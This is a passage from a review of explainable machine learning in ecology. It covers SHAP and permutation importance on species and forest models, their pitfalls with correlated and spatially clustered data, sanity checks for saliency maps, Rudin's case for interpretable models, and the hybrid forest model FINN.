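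Gevaert, Aguiar Pedro and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable few-shot learning workflow for detecting invasive and exotic tree species*, used a Siamese network, which scores the similarity of two pictures from 0 to 1. They first trained it on pairs of overhead pictures of five other kinds of tree, then refined it with at most three drone pictures for each of six new classes. The network compares a new tree crown with these labelled pictures and assigns it the class it resembles most. With three examples per class, the better of two versions reached an F1 score of 0.86.

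The explanation consists of the labelled pictures with their similarity scores. A park ranger sees the unknown crown beside its closest matches and can judge whether they look alike. In one case, one of the three pictures was a false match, but its similarity was only 0.07, a sign that the user could disregard it. This kind of explanation suits the task because a ranger with too few pictures to train a network also has too few to test it.

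Gevaert and colleagues scored the explanations, which few studies do. After refinement with three examples, "correctness" was 0.60. Their formula counts an example as correct if it belongs to the class the network predicted and that prediction was right. The score therefore mixes the quality of the explanation with the accuracy of the network and doesn't measure faithfulness. "Continuity" was 0.81, so about one in five of the examples shown changed when the team slightly altered a crown's picture, for instance by rotating it. They left tests with real users to later research.

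The tests used 82 crowns that experts had already cut out and labelled. A real survey would include many native trees outside the six classes, and a network that always assigns the closest class would label some of them as palms. The program could use its similarity scores to leave a crown unnamed if it resembles none of the six classes. Nobody has yet shown that rangers find more palms, or make fewer wasted trips, with the pictures than without them.

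### What determines how many tree species grow in a place?

Brugere, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Improved prediction of tree species richness and interpretability of environmental drivers*, used 143,810 plots from the US Forest Inventory and Analysis program. They divided the 48 contiguous states into cells of 20 by 20 km and counted the tree species that crews had recorded in each. The 15,310 cells with plots had between 1 and 60 recorded species, with a median of 12. The team then predicted these counts from 20 variables describing climate, terrain, soil and forest area.

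| Model | Variation explained (R²) in test cells | Average error (species) |
|---|---|---|
| Generalised linear model | 0.74 | 4.7 |
| Random forest | 0.90 | 2.9 |
| Neural network, one fixed design | 0.89 | 3.1 |
| Neural network, tuned design | 0.91 | 2.9 |

The linear model performed worse even though the team had fitted it to all the cells, including the test cells. But the team chose the test cells at random, which can make a flexible model look more accurate than it is, as the painting study showed. A cell in the middle of a forested region has on average six training cells among its eight neighbours. The scores are therefore poor support for the team's suggestion that the models could forecast richness under climate change.

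Brugere and colleagues applied SHAP only to the random forest, because explaining the neural networks would have taken much more computation. The study therefore does not show how the neural networks work, although one of them was the most accurate model. The random forest's explanations may not apply to them, because two models with nearly the same accuracy can rely on different variables.

For the random forest, the aridity index (which, despite its name, is higher in wetter places) ranked first, followed by forest area, altitude, rainfall in the driest quarter and average temperature. SHAP also showed that the effects are nonlinear. Dry conditions strongly lower the predicted number of species, while in the humid Southeast the effect of moisture depends on forest area.

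The linear model ranked the variables differently. Its coefficient for the aridity index was negative, which would mean that wetter places have fewer species, while its coefficient for annual rainfall was large and positive. Because the two variables are correlated, a regression can split their joint effect into a large positive coefficient and a smaller negative one, neither of which makes sense alone. The SHAP result is more plausible, so in this case the explanation of the black box was easier to interpret than the simple model's coefficients.

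The importance of forest area needs more caution. The program has about one plot for every 24 km² of forest, so a fully forested cell contains about 17 plots and a cell with a quarter as much forest contains about four. According to an earlier study that the team cites, the species count keeps rising until about 20 plots have been sampled. Cells with little forest will therefore have low counts partly because crews looked in fewer places. Brugere and colleagues take the result as support for protecting forests in sparsely forested regions. That may be good policy, but SHAP cannot separate the effect of forest area on the number of tree species present from the effect of sampling on the number counted. Counting species in the same number of plots per cell would help separate the two.

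### Checking a fast substitute for a vegetation model

An inventory records the carbon in a forest today, but planners also want to know how much a replanted forest will hold in 2100. Vegetation models estimate this by simulating how plants establish, grow and die. These models are slow, so researchers train machine learning models, called emulators, to imitate their output. In *Emulating grid-based forest carbon dynamics using machine learning* (2025), Natel, Martín Belda and colleagues built a random forest and a neural network to imitate the vegetation model LPJ-GUESS. On one processor, a test run that took LPJ-GUESS 96 minutes took either emulator less than three seconds.

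The team used SHAP to check whether the emulators respond to the same inputs as the original model. Many of the 15 inputs are correlated, so they summed the SHAP values within groups, such as climate or soil. This makes the result more reliable but hides the effect of any single variable.

For carbon stocks, both emulators relied most on how much carbon the site held before the forest was last cleared. For soil carbon, hardly anything else affected their predictions. Soil carbon changes slowly, so the neural network could explain 98–99% of its variation in the future scenarios mostly by repeating the starting value. For carbon in living plants, where an emulator has to predict growth, the network explained 52–62% of the variation. Natel and colleagues warn that this dependence on the starting value may limit the emulators' ability to predict how soils respond to warming.

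The two emulators relied on different inputs to predict carbon flows, such as the yearly growth of plants. The random forest again relied most on the starting carbon, while the neural network relied more on climate, carbon dioxide and the time since clearing. The neural network also predicted plant growth better in the warmest scenario, with an R² of 0.63 against 0.53. The SHAP results suggest this is because the random forest depended on starting carbon, which stays the same however much the climate warms. The team counted the SHAP result in the neural network's favour, so the explanation influenced the choice of model, although the neural network's higher accuracy also supported that choice.

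Emulators are unusually good for testing explanations, because researchers can raise the temperature by two degrees in LPJ-GUESS and check whether SHAP was right, which they cannot do on a real continent. Natel and colleagues instead compared their results with published studies of LPJ-GUESS's sensitivity, and the match was only rough. They had also run LPJ-GUESS with temperature, rainfall and carbon dioxide varied separately, as training data for an earlier version of the emulator that did not work well. Those runs could be used to test the explanations.

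### Has any inventory changed its fieldwork?

None of these studies reports a change in how crews measure plots, and national inventories have good reason to make such changes slowly. Sweden has used the same method to estimate the main forest variables since 2003. If it changed the method, a difference between two surveys might reflect the new method instead of a change in the forest.

Collections of laser scans are easier to change. Straker and colleagues propose common rules for scanning and processing trees, more scans from different regions and scanners, and tests on fully independent data. They also suggest that researchers might scan only the most informative parts of each tree, which could reduce the number of trees needed. This depends on the heatmaps identifying those parts correctly. For ash, it would have meant scanning bent stems. Scanning ash trees in more forests is safer,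 because it would improve the network even if the heatmaps were wrong.

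## When do explanations mislead?

Most uses of an explanation, unlike scanning extra ash trees, are safe only if the explanation is right. For example, a manager might dig a waterhole because a LIME explanation highlighted dry-season rain, or a biologist might publish a ranking of climate variables. Researchers now understand fairly well how explanations go wrong, mostly from simulations in which they set the correct answer themselves.

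### Temperature and elevation on one mountain

Air cools by about 6 °C for every 1,000 m of height, so on a mountain a model can use temperature or elevation to the same effect. Suppose an alpine plant responds only to temperature, and an ecologist knows how suitable four sites are:

| Site | Elevation | Temperature | Suitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coast | 0 m | 25 °C | 0 |
| Foothills | 1,000 m | 19 °C | 0.33 |
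| Upper slope | 2,000 m | 13 °C | 0.67 |
| Summit | 3,000 m | 7 °C | 1 |

Three models fit these sites perfectly. The first calculates the score as (25 − temperature) / 18, the second as elevation / 3,000, and the third averages the other two. To measure how much each model relies on temperature, the ecologist shuffles the temperature column. Suppose the shuffle reverses the column, so that the coast gets 7 °C and the summit 25 °C. The temperature model now scores the coast 1 instead of 0 and the summit 0 instead of 1, and its average error over the four sites rises from 0 to 0.67.

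| Model | Importance of temperature | Importance of elevation | Change on the upper slope after 3 °C of warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | 0.67 | 0 | −0.17 |
| Elevation only | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Average of the two | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.08 |

Only the temperature model correctly predicts the effect of warming, but the data give no reason to prefer it. A random forest tends to resemble the averaged model because it considers only some of the variables at each split. When those include elevation but not temperature, the tree splits on elevation. Elevation then gets part of the credit that belongs to temperature, the only variable of the two that affects the plant.

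### Shuffling creates places that do not exist

The importance scores above are based partly on predictions for a coast at 7 °C and a summit at 25 °C, which do not exist on this mountain. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives a more extreme example. If a model uses both sex and pregnancy, shuffling one of them means testing the model on pregnant men.

They showed this by training a random forest on 200 points, with an outcome that depended on only one of two strongly correlated variables. The forest roughly matched the true relationship near the data, but farther away its predictions varied with both variables, because its trees based them on whichever real points lay at the edge of the data. Shuffling spread the points over the whole range, so much of the importance score came from regions where the forest had no training data.

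Hooker and Mentch simulated ten variables with known weights and 2,000 records. When all ten were independent, a random forest, a neural network and a linear regression ranked them in the same order. They then strongly correlated two variables that each had a weight of 1. The forest and the network ranked this pair above three other variables with the same weight, and often above one with a weight of 1.2. More records reduced the error, but at the strongest correlation it persisted even with 5,000.

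Correlation can inflate a variable's importance as well as dilute it. Shuffling temperature can create an impossible site, such as a coast at 7 °C. If a tree groups that site with real summits, its prediction changes by the whole difference between coast and summit, including any effect of elevation itself. Temperature's importance score then includes elevation's effect as well as its own.

The regression kept the right order throughout, but this counts less in its favour than it seems, because the true relationship was a weighted sum, the same shape a regression uses to extrapolate into regions without data. If the relationship had been curved, the regression could have been wrong there too.

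Kernel SHAP and LIME can also test the model on impossible places. LIME treats the variables as if they were independent, as Salih (2024) notes in *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*. Changing the method therefore doesn't solve the problem if the new one creates impossible places in the same way.

### Remedies for correlated variables

An ecologist can avoid testing a model on impossible combinations of conditions by removing a variable and refitting the model. But if temperature and elevation determine each other on a mountain, a model refitted without one would still predict perfectly from the other. Both variables would get an importance of zero because either can replace the other, and the zeros are easy to misread as meaning that neither matters.

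Conditional permutation shuffles temperatures only among sites at similar elevations. Yu and colleagues tested it on simulated species richness, which depended most on temperature, then rainfall, then fire. When the model also included two irrelevant but correlated variables, conditional permutation, unlike ordinary permutation, still ranked the three real causes correctly. But it exaggerated the importance of temperature, understated that of rainfall and fire, and varied more from sample to sample than the other measures.

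Statisticians are still working on better versions. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, propose three that they report reduce or eliminate the extrapolation. One is a form of conditional shuffling, another restricts the design of ALE plots, and the third uses "knockoffs", artificial copies of a variable that keep its correlations with the other variables but carry no extra information about the outcome.

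Choosing the variables well may matter more than choosing the method. Yu and colleagues compared partial dependence curves with the true ones on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Removing the two irrelevant variables raised the match from 0.5 to 0.8 for temperature, from 0.7 to 0.9 for rainfall and from 0 to 0.8 for fire. Collecting more records helped little until those variables were removed, and then it helped up to about 2,000 records.

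Yu and colleagues knew which variables to remove because they had created the variables themselves. A field ecologist who drops one of two correlated variables may drop the real cause, and all the importance will then be assigned to the other variable without any loss of accuracy. If biological knowledge doesn't show which one to keep, it is better to keep both and report their joint importance, as the team that built the forest-carbon emulators did with groups of climate and soil variables.

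### From the model to the plant

An explanation can be completely faithful to a model and still mislead. An explanation of the elevation-only model would correctly show that the model relies on elevation, but a reader might conclude that the plant does too. The documentation of the *shap* software warns about this in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, including SHAP's co-inventor Scott Lundberg. They write that it is tempting to assume such tools show which variables to manipulate to change an outcome.

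Ecologists disagree about whether a predictive model can ever support a causal conclusion. Arif and MacNeil argued in 2022 that predictive models are the wrong tool for causal inference, because a variable can improve predictions while biasing the estimated effect of another variable. They want ecologists to draw a diagram of what causes what, then choose the model's variables using the backdoor criterion, a rule developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Under this rule, researchers include enough variables to block every path that links the cause and the outcome other than through the cause's own effects, and they leave out variables that are consequences of the cause.

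Suppose an ecologist wants to know how much paved land harms stream insects:

| Variable | Why it is related to both | In the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of the land | Flat land is easier to build on, and its slow streams hold different insects | Yes, or paving gets the blame for slow water |
| Water temperature | Paving warms the stream, which harms insects | No, or part of paving's effect disappears |
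| Number of fish | Paving harms fish, and fish go hungry where insects are few | No, or the estimate is distorted |

Fish numbers would probably improve the predictions, so an ecologist who selected variables by accuracy would keep them.

Pichler and Hartig (2023), in *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?*, accept the same rule. They disagree about what follows from it, arguing that once a researcher has chosen the variables this way, some machine learning models can estimate effects about as well as a regression. They tested this by simulation, using an explanation that works for any model, the average conditional effect:

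$$\text{ACE}_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\partial \hat{f}(x_i)}{\partial x_{ik}}$$

This measure is the average change in the prediction per unit of variable *k* when *k* is raised slightly in each of the *n* records. For a linear regression, it equals the ordinary coefficient.

In Pichler and Hartig's main test, one variable had an effect of 1 and another, correlated with it at 0.9, had none. With 1,000 records, the random forest wrongly attributed the most effect to the second variable, an error they call "causal spillover". Boosted trees and a regression that penalises large coefficients attributed less to it. A neural network was nearly unbiased, but only without the usual safeguards against memorising the data. With dropout, a safeguard that switches off random neurons during training, its biases were similar to the forest's.

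Other results of theirs are less encouraging for ecologists:

- Neural networks and boosted trees needed far more training steps to separate two strongly correlated variables than to predict well. Most researchers stop training once the error on test data levels off, which may be too early.
- With 100 variables and 50 to 600 records, closer to many field studies, every machine learning method was biased. The forest was worst.
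- The settings that gave the best predictions were not those that gave the best effects. The difference was small, which is fortunate, because with real data only the predictions can be checked.

Pichler and Hartig also simulated a study of smoking, diet and lung cancer. Including lung volume, which both smoking and cancer affect, improved a model's predictions for new patients from the same kind of study but worsened them in a simulated clinical trial, where the usual links between the variables no longer held. An ecologist who forecasts a species' range under a new climate faces a similar change, which is a good reason to choose variables by their causal roles even if prediction is the only aim.

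The simulations favour Pichler and Hartig's case because all the effects were linear and the researchers knew the true causal diagram. notstatschat's *Are predictive models enough?* (2026), a statistician's blog post, raises a problem that no algorithm can solve, which is that people who build predictive models usually start from the variables they have, whereas causal theory can identify variables they need but lack.

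Most species distribution models start with layers from a climate database rather than a causal diagram, so their explanations can't be read as causal. A causal reading is defensible if ecologists know the main causes well enough to draw the diagram, have measured everything that affects both cause and outcome, and use a model that can separate correlated variables. A partial dependence plot is then useful because it averages over the other variables in the same way as the standard formula for removing their influence. *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* explores this use of the plots.

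A model that accurately predicts where a species occurs may not describe how well its populations are doing. Ecologists have used species distribution models to estimate properties ranging from occurrence to genetic diversity. Lee-Yaw, McCune and colleagues (2022) give their conclusion about this in the title of their paper, *Species distribution models rarely predict the biology of real populations*. A SHAP value for rainfall is rainfall's contribution to the model's suitability score, and is even weaker evidence about births and deaths than the score itself.

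### Species invented on a computer

Nobody knows how much rainfall really matters to elephants, so nobody can check whether an explanation of the elephant model is correct. In *Testing the ability of species distribution models to infer variable importance*, Smith and Santos (2020) avoided this problem by inventing species. They wrote the rule that determined where each species lived, generated records from it, and fitted three kinds of model: additive models, boosted trees and Maxent, a program popular with ecologists who have only presence records. They measured each variable's importance by shuffling its values, and compared the results with those of an "omniscient" model that used the rule itself.

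In the easiest test, one variable determined where the species lived and the other had no influence. The models could not reliably tell them apart in several common situations:

- The correlation between the two variables was stronger than 0.7.
- There were too few records. The minimum lay between 8 and 64, depending on the case.
- The species occupied more than half of the area.
- The study area was small, or the environmental maps were coarse and varied abruptly from place to place.

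The models underestimated the importance of two equally important variables for species with narrow or intermediate tolerances, but exaggerated the effect of the more important variable when one mattered more. Additive models and Maxent distinguished the important variable from the irrelevant one more reliably than boosted trees did, but none of the three consistently estimated the size of a variable's influence well.

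A model could predict accurately and still rank the importance of its variables incorrectly. This is the most important result for readers of explained models, because ecologists often cite a good AUC as the reason to trust the explanation. Smith and Santos conclude that measuring importance probably requires better data than accurate prediction does.

Smith and Santos found shuffling more robust than measures built into a particular algorithm, such as Maxent's own, while Yu and colleagues found the measures built into trees more accurate than shuffling. They tested different built-in measures on different simulated worlds, so both can be right, but neither result justifies a general recommendation.

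### Why methods disagree

Two explanations of the same model can differ without either containing a mistake. The averaged mountain model shows how:

| What the ecologist does | Temperature | Elevation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffles the whole column | 0.33 | 0.33 | How much does this model use the variable? |
| Shuffles only among sites that match on the other variable | 0 | 0 | Does the variable add anything once the other is known? |
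| Removes the variable and refits | 0 | 0 | Can the other variable replace it? |

All six numbers are correct, but the ecologist cannot tell from them that the plant responds only to temperature. No method could determine this from the four sites, because they include no cold coast and no warm summit. The ecologist would need records from a colder region, where the same temperatures occur at lower elevations, or an experiment that warms some plants.

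Disagreement between explanation methods can also reveal overfitting. A variable with large Shapley values but almost no permutation importance on held-out data has probably helped the model memorise its training data. This comparison would suit the American stream model, which did much better on its training streams than on new ones.

Agreement between explanation methods is weaker evidence if the methods share a flaw. Permutation importance, partial dependence and Kernel SHAP all combine predictor values that never occur together, so they can agree on an answer that depends on the model's predictions for conditions that don't exist.

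### Heatmaps that outlive the network

A heatmap should change if the network changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained image network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, until nothing it had learned was left. After each step, they made a new heatmap for the same picture, such as one of a junco, a small North American songbird.

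Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test, because their heatmaps changed as more of the network was randomized. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at each layer, gave nearly the same heatmap however much of the network was random. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation's heatmap by Grad-CAM's. The heatmaps from these two methods also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in a picture and needs no training.

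Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of the junco remained visible after several blocks of the network had become random, although the pattern of positive and negative values had changed completely. The reason lies in the formula:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\big(b + t\,(x-b)\big)\,dt$$

Here *x* is the picture, *b* is a baseline such as a blank picture, *i* is one pixel, *S* is the score, and *t* runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the picture. The first factor does not depend on the network, so the picture is visible in the explanation whatever the weights are. With a black baseline, the first factor is also zero for every black pixel, so a crow on snow would get almost no importance even if the score depended only on the crow. Bent and colleagues, who list the method as suitable for ecological pictures, warn that its results can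 depend on the baseline. For dark animals, an ecologist could compare a black baseline with a blurred one.

In a further test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a network until it had memorised the shuffled labels. The network could only guess on new pictures, but guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten zero, as if the network had recognised the digit. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods fully passed both checks.

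Ecologists have used a similar idea for longer, for example in Olden and Jackson's 2002 randomization test. For a modern species classifier, randomizing the weights takes much less computation than their test because it needs no retraining.

A method that fails these checks is useless for finding out what a network learned, and even one that passes may be wrong. Grad-CAM passed, yet it can highlight the wrong part of the picture when a network does not average its feature maps. The checks therefore complement the deletion test, which measures whether the highlighted regions affect the score.

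### Maps that memorise where the plots are

The case for trusting an explanation usually begins with the model's accuracy, which is easy to overstate when the data are clustered. *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models* (Ploton, Mortier and colleagues, 2020) gives a severe example, using an inventory of 11.8 million trees in central Africa. The researchers combined the plots into about 60,000 squares of 1 km and trained a random forest to predict the above-ground weight of living trees from 36 satellite, climate and terrain variables.

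| Test | Variation explained | Typical error (tonnes per hectare) |
|---|---|---|
| Random tenth of the squares held back | 53% | 56.5 |
| Whole regions held back | 14% | 77.5 |
| Predicting the average everywhere | none | 82 |

Squares up to about 120 km apart had similar forest, so a test square chosen at random almost always had very similar squares in the training data. When Ploton and colleagues removed all training squares within 50 km of a test square, the random forest model explained about 15% of the variation. When they extended that distance beyond 100 km, the model explained almost none.

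They then trained a random forest on latitude and longitude alone, and it did about as well as the one with 36 variables. A model could also predict a square's location from those variables to within about 25 km. A ranking of the 36 variables would therefore have shown which ones best identify a location, but a reader would have taken it for a list of what makes forests heavy. The usual check, looking for spatial patterns in the model's errors, would have missed the problem because the random forest had fitted the pattern.

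Spatial validation does not always lower a model's measured performance this much. *Mapping the density of giant trees in the Amazon* also used a random forest, and its typical error rose from 4.8 to 10.5 trees per km² under spatial validation. The model still explained about 60% of the variation, so an explanation of it can describe a real pattern in tree density.

Two analyses from 2026 show that the problem extends to the conclusions. In *Interpreting random forests and navigating illusions of importance in spatial data*, Dumelle (2026) compared random forests that account for spatial dependence with ordinary ones, using simulated data and data from 1,061 North American river catchments. A variable that changes smoothly across a map often correlates with an outcome that does too, even if the two are unrelated, so an ordinary forest overestimates its importance. Accounting for spatial dependence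 could improve predictions, and it shifted importance towards variables with a more meaningful relationship to the outcome.

Wang (2026), in *Measure what the coarsening removes*, asked whether finer climate maps improve ecological models. Models using fine maps never outperformed models using coarse averages of those maps when the test data came from separate blocks of land, but the conclusion reversed when the test data were random subsets. Wang also found that over one municipality, coarsening the map removed only 12% of the variation in climate, too little to test whether finer maps help.

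Splitting the data by location is a remedy only if the blocks are large enough. Della Vedova and Wahde (2024), in *Naturalness Indicators of Forests in Southern Sweden*, divided their study area into squares of 1.28 km and assigned them at random to training, validation and testing. No patch of ground is in both the training and the test data, but a test square can lie right beside a training square. Whether that matters depends on the distance at which the naturalness of two forests becomes unrelated, which researchers can measure. Ploton and colleagues measured this kind of distance for their own data and used clusters up to 150 km across, which still proved slightly too small.

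Some ecologists add coordinates to the model to deal with spatial patterns. Milà, Ludwig and colleagues noted that researchers often do this with random forests, although nobody had assessed when it is suitable. Whether or not this improves predictions, it complicates the explanation, which must then divide importance between the coordinates and every other variable that varies across the map.

Even where randomly chosen test plots measure a model's accuracy fairly, as in the dense grid of French timber plots, the explanation can mislead. A model can predict values between plots very well from variables that identify the neighbourhood, and those variables will then rank as the most important.

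### Checks before reporting an explanation

1. **Plot the variables against each other.** Where a correlation exceeds about 0.7, report the pair or group as one.
2. **Test the model on distant blocks**, and compare it with a model that has only coordinates. If the coordinates do as well, do not interpret the variables.
3. **Draw the causal diagram before choosing variables**, and write down which ones are missing. Without a diagram, "the model relied on rainfall" is an acceptable sentence and "rainfall limits the species" is not.
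4. **Refit the model several times** with different random seeds and subsets of the records, and report how much the ranking moves.
5. **Use a second method that alters the data differently**, such as conditional shuffling alongside ordinary shuffling.
6. **Break the model on purpose.** For a heatmap, randomise the network's weights. For a table, shuffle the outcome and refit. If the explanation looks the same, discard it.
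7. **Invent a species** on the same map, with the same number of records and known causes, and see whether the method finds them. Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues (2025), in *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*, used synthetic maps with known answers in much the same way. This check takes the most work, but it is the only one here that tests the whole procedure against a correct answer.

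## Can a model be built so that it needs no explanation afterwards?

An explanation of a black-box model takes work to check and may still be wrong. A model that people can read directly would avoid some of that work. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should use only such models for decisions with serious consequences.

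### The case against explaining black boxes

Rudin's first objection is that a post-hoc explanation cannot match the black box completely, because if it did, people could use the explanation and discard the black box. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the user does not know which ones.

An explanation can also reproduce a model's predictions using the wrong variables. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Journalists fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replied that COMPAS might not use race at all, since age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data and could produce the same pattern. An ecologist would make the same mistake by attributing a random forest's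 prediction to elevation when the model had used temperature.

People accept these risks because they expect black boxes to be more accurate. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy must be traded for interpretability, at least for tables of meaningful variables. While predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, Rudin's team found that algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained more by using the results to find and correct faults in the data. Three rules about age, sex and past offences predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

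Rudin also gives a technical reason to expect that accurate interpretable models exist. The "Rashomon set" is the set of all models that fit the data about equally well. If it is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. The three models of the alpine plant are a small example, since all fit the four sites perfectly and two are one-line formulas. An ecologist can read the elevation formula and reject it, knowing that a plant sensitive to cold will respond to warming. This is a strong reason to prefer readable models in ecology, because biological knowledge can decide between models that fit the data equally well. The argument does not guarantee that a simple model exists for any particular dataset, or that anyone can find it.

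Rudin suggests that regulators could ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) puts the burden of proof on whoever deploys the black box, and predicts that this would rule out black boxes for nearly all such decisions. Rudin's weaker proposal is to require organisations to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. Ecologists could do this with little extra work. Such reporting would be useful for a model that informs the protection of a species, but is hardly necessary for a program that discards empty photographs.

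### Replies to Rudin

Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023), in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, do not directly dispute Rudin's conclusion but find gaps in the reasoning. They argue that some methods that use a model's internal signals are faithful, and cite Grad-CAM, which passed the test with randomised weights. HiResCAM is a better example, because Draelos and Carin proved that it is faithful for one class of networks. Its heatmaps still show only where the evidence is, but Crook and colleagues argue that an incomplete explanation can be enough to expose a fault. The heatmaps of ash trees support this point, because highlighting a bend in the stem was enough to raise a suspicion that researchers can test.

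*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) distinguishes understanding a model from understanding the phenomenon it describes. Scientists mostly want to understand the phenomenon, and they often do so through simplifications. On this view, an approximate explanation is useful if it produces a hypothesis that researchers then test. SHAP need not describe the random forest exactly to suggest that restoring floodplains would help the spirlin, because an experiment in the river could confirm or refute the idea. Oh's defence depends on such experiments, but none of the ecological studies described earlier has done one.

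A third reply comes from medicine. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* accepts that explanations only approximate a black box, but argues that they can still help doctors understand it and improve the combined accuracy of doctors and software. This claim is about how people use explanations, so testing it in ecology would require studying ecologists at work.

### One curve for each variable

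The most practical interpretable model for tables of environmental variables is the additive model. Its boosted version, the Explainable Boosting Machine, came from Microsoft Research. *InterpretML* (2019), which describes the software, gives the formula:

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i,j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Each *f* with one subscript is a curve for one variable, and each *f* with two is a surface for a pair of variables that interact. The function *g* converts the expected outcome to a scale on which the effects add up, usually the logarithm of the odds for presence and absence. Suppose the constant β₀ is −1, and at one site rainfall adds 1.5, temperature adds 0.7 and soil subtracts 0.2. The total of 1 corresponds to a probability of presence of 0.73. The model adds up these contributions to make its prediction, so nobody has to estimate them afterwards with LIME or SHAP.

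The training algorithm builds the curves from small decision trees. It fits a tree that uses only rainfall, adds a small fraction of that tree's prediction to the model, then fits the next tree to the remaining errors using only temperature. It continues through all the variables and repeats the cycle many times. The finished model may contain thousands of trees, but because every rainfall tree depends on rainfall alone, the rainfall trees add up to a single curve that an ecologist can print. In ordinary boosted trees, one tree can use several variables, so the trees do not add up to one curve per variable.

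Correlated variables remain a problem even when the curves can be read. On the mountain where temperature and elevation are correlated, this algorithm would probably give each about half of the effect, because it adjusts their curves in turn, by a small step each time. The result would resemble the averaged model, which predicted only half of the true loss under warming. The ecologist would at least see both curves and could remove elevation before fitting the model again.

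Additive models also become hard to read as they grow. Rudin cites research suggesting that people can hold about seven items in mind at once, but the plant benchmark *SAGE* has 52 variables. With one curve per variable for each of its 5,771 species, there would be about 300,000 curves, and each species would also have 1,326 possible pairs of variables. An ecologist studying one rare plant could choose eight variables and examine every curve. Someone mapping thousands of species would have to summarise the curves, and summaries can mislead, as explanations can.

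### A forest model with one unknown part

Additive models are readable but contain no ecology beyond the choice of variables. Foresters have long used models made of ecological equations for how trees grow, compete and die. These equations are easy to read, but some are little more than educated guesses, and a wrong one can distort the whole model. *Inferring Processes within Dynamic Forest Models Using Hybrid Modeling* introduced Forest Informed Neural Networks (FINN), a forest model in which a neural network can replace any equation that ecologists do not trust. Pichler and Käber (2025) built FINN on the same principles as JABOWA, a forest model from 1972.

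FINN divides a forest into small patches and groups the trees in each patch by species and trunk diameter. In every time step, it updates the groups in this order:

1. **Light.** FINN estimates the height of each tree from its diameter. It adds up the trunk cross-sections of all taller trees in the patch, weighted by how much shade each species casts, and subtracts the total from full light.
2. **Growth.** Each trunk thickens by a percentage that depends on light, size and the environment.
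3. **Death.** Each tree has a probability of dying that depends on its growth, light, size and environment.
4. **Regeneration.** New trees appear in numbers that depend on the light at the forest floor and the environment.

In the version with equations only, growth is a product of three factors:

$$g = \text{light factor} \times \text{size factor} \times \text{environment factor}$$

If the factors are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1, the trunk grows by 4%, so a 20 cm trunk reaches 20.8 cm. The light factor follows a curve that rises and then levels off, since ecologists usually assume that extra light stops helping at some point. In the hybrid version, a network with two layers of 50 neurons receives the diameter, number of trees, light, species and environment, and returns the growth rate directly, so nobody has to specify the shape of any growth curve. The equations for light, death and regeneration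 stay the same.

#### Training through the simulation

Pichler and Käber train the network together with the rest of the forest model. Training it separately on measured growth and then inserting it would be simpler, but they argue that this often works badly because the parts of a forest model affect one another. FINN starts from one census of the forest, simulates the years to the next, and compares the result with what the crews counted. If the simulated forest contains too much wood, the trees may have grown too fast or too few may have died. The software therefore works backwards through the simulation to find how much each of the network's weights and each parameter of the equations contributed to the error, then adjusts them all at the same time.

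This works only if small changes in a parameter produce small changes in the result. FINN therefore calculates shade with a steep but smooth curve. A strict rule that only taller trees cast shade would break the calculation, because the shade would jump from nothing to its full value at a single height. The team also stopped the backward calculation at each census, because running it through the whole time series took too much computing and probably made the signal fade.

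#### Recovering a known curve

Pichler and Käber tested whether the network can find the right relationship by simulating a forest of one species at 20 sites along an environmental gradient, with trees growing best in the middle. They then fitted two models to ten years of the simulated data, one that assumed a straight-line effect of the environment and one that used a network for growth. The network recovered the hump-shaped curve, while the straight-line model missed it and predicted tree numbers, growth and deaths less accurately.

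The test favoured the hybrid because every equation outside the growth process was exactly right. For a real forest, the other equations would also be partly wrong, and the network might compensate for their errors. Its curve would then describe growth plus those corrections.

#### Fifty hectares in Panama

Pichler and Käber then used censuses from a 50-hectare plot on Barro Colorado Island in Panama, where crews measured the trees seven times between 1985 and 2015. They sorted 281 species of trees and shrubs into five types by how they grow and reproduce. They tested each model on blocks of the plot left out of its training and scored it by rank correlation, where 1 means that predictions and observations come in the same order.

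| Model | Basal area and number of trees | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| Equations only | above 0.9 | about 0.5 |
| Neural network only | 0.5–0.8 | slightly higher than the equations |
| Equations, with a network for growth | above 0.9 | about 0.9 |

The hybrid was the most accurate overall, but the rise in its growth score from 0.5 to 0.9 may be partly due to the training. The team weighted errors in growth ten times as heavily when training the hybrid, but not for the equations-only version. All the models also predicted less well within a single type than across all five, so part of each high score comes from telling the types apart.

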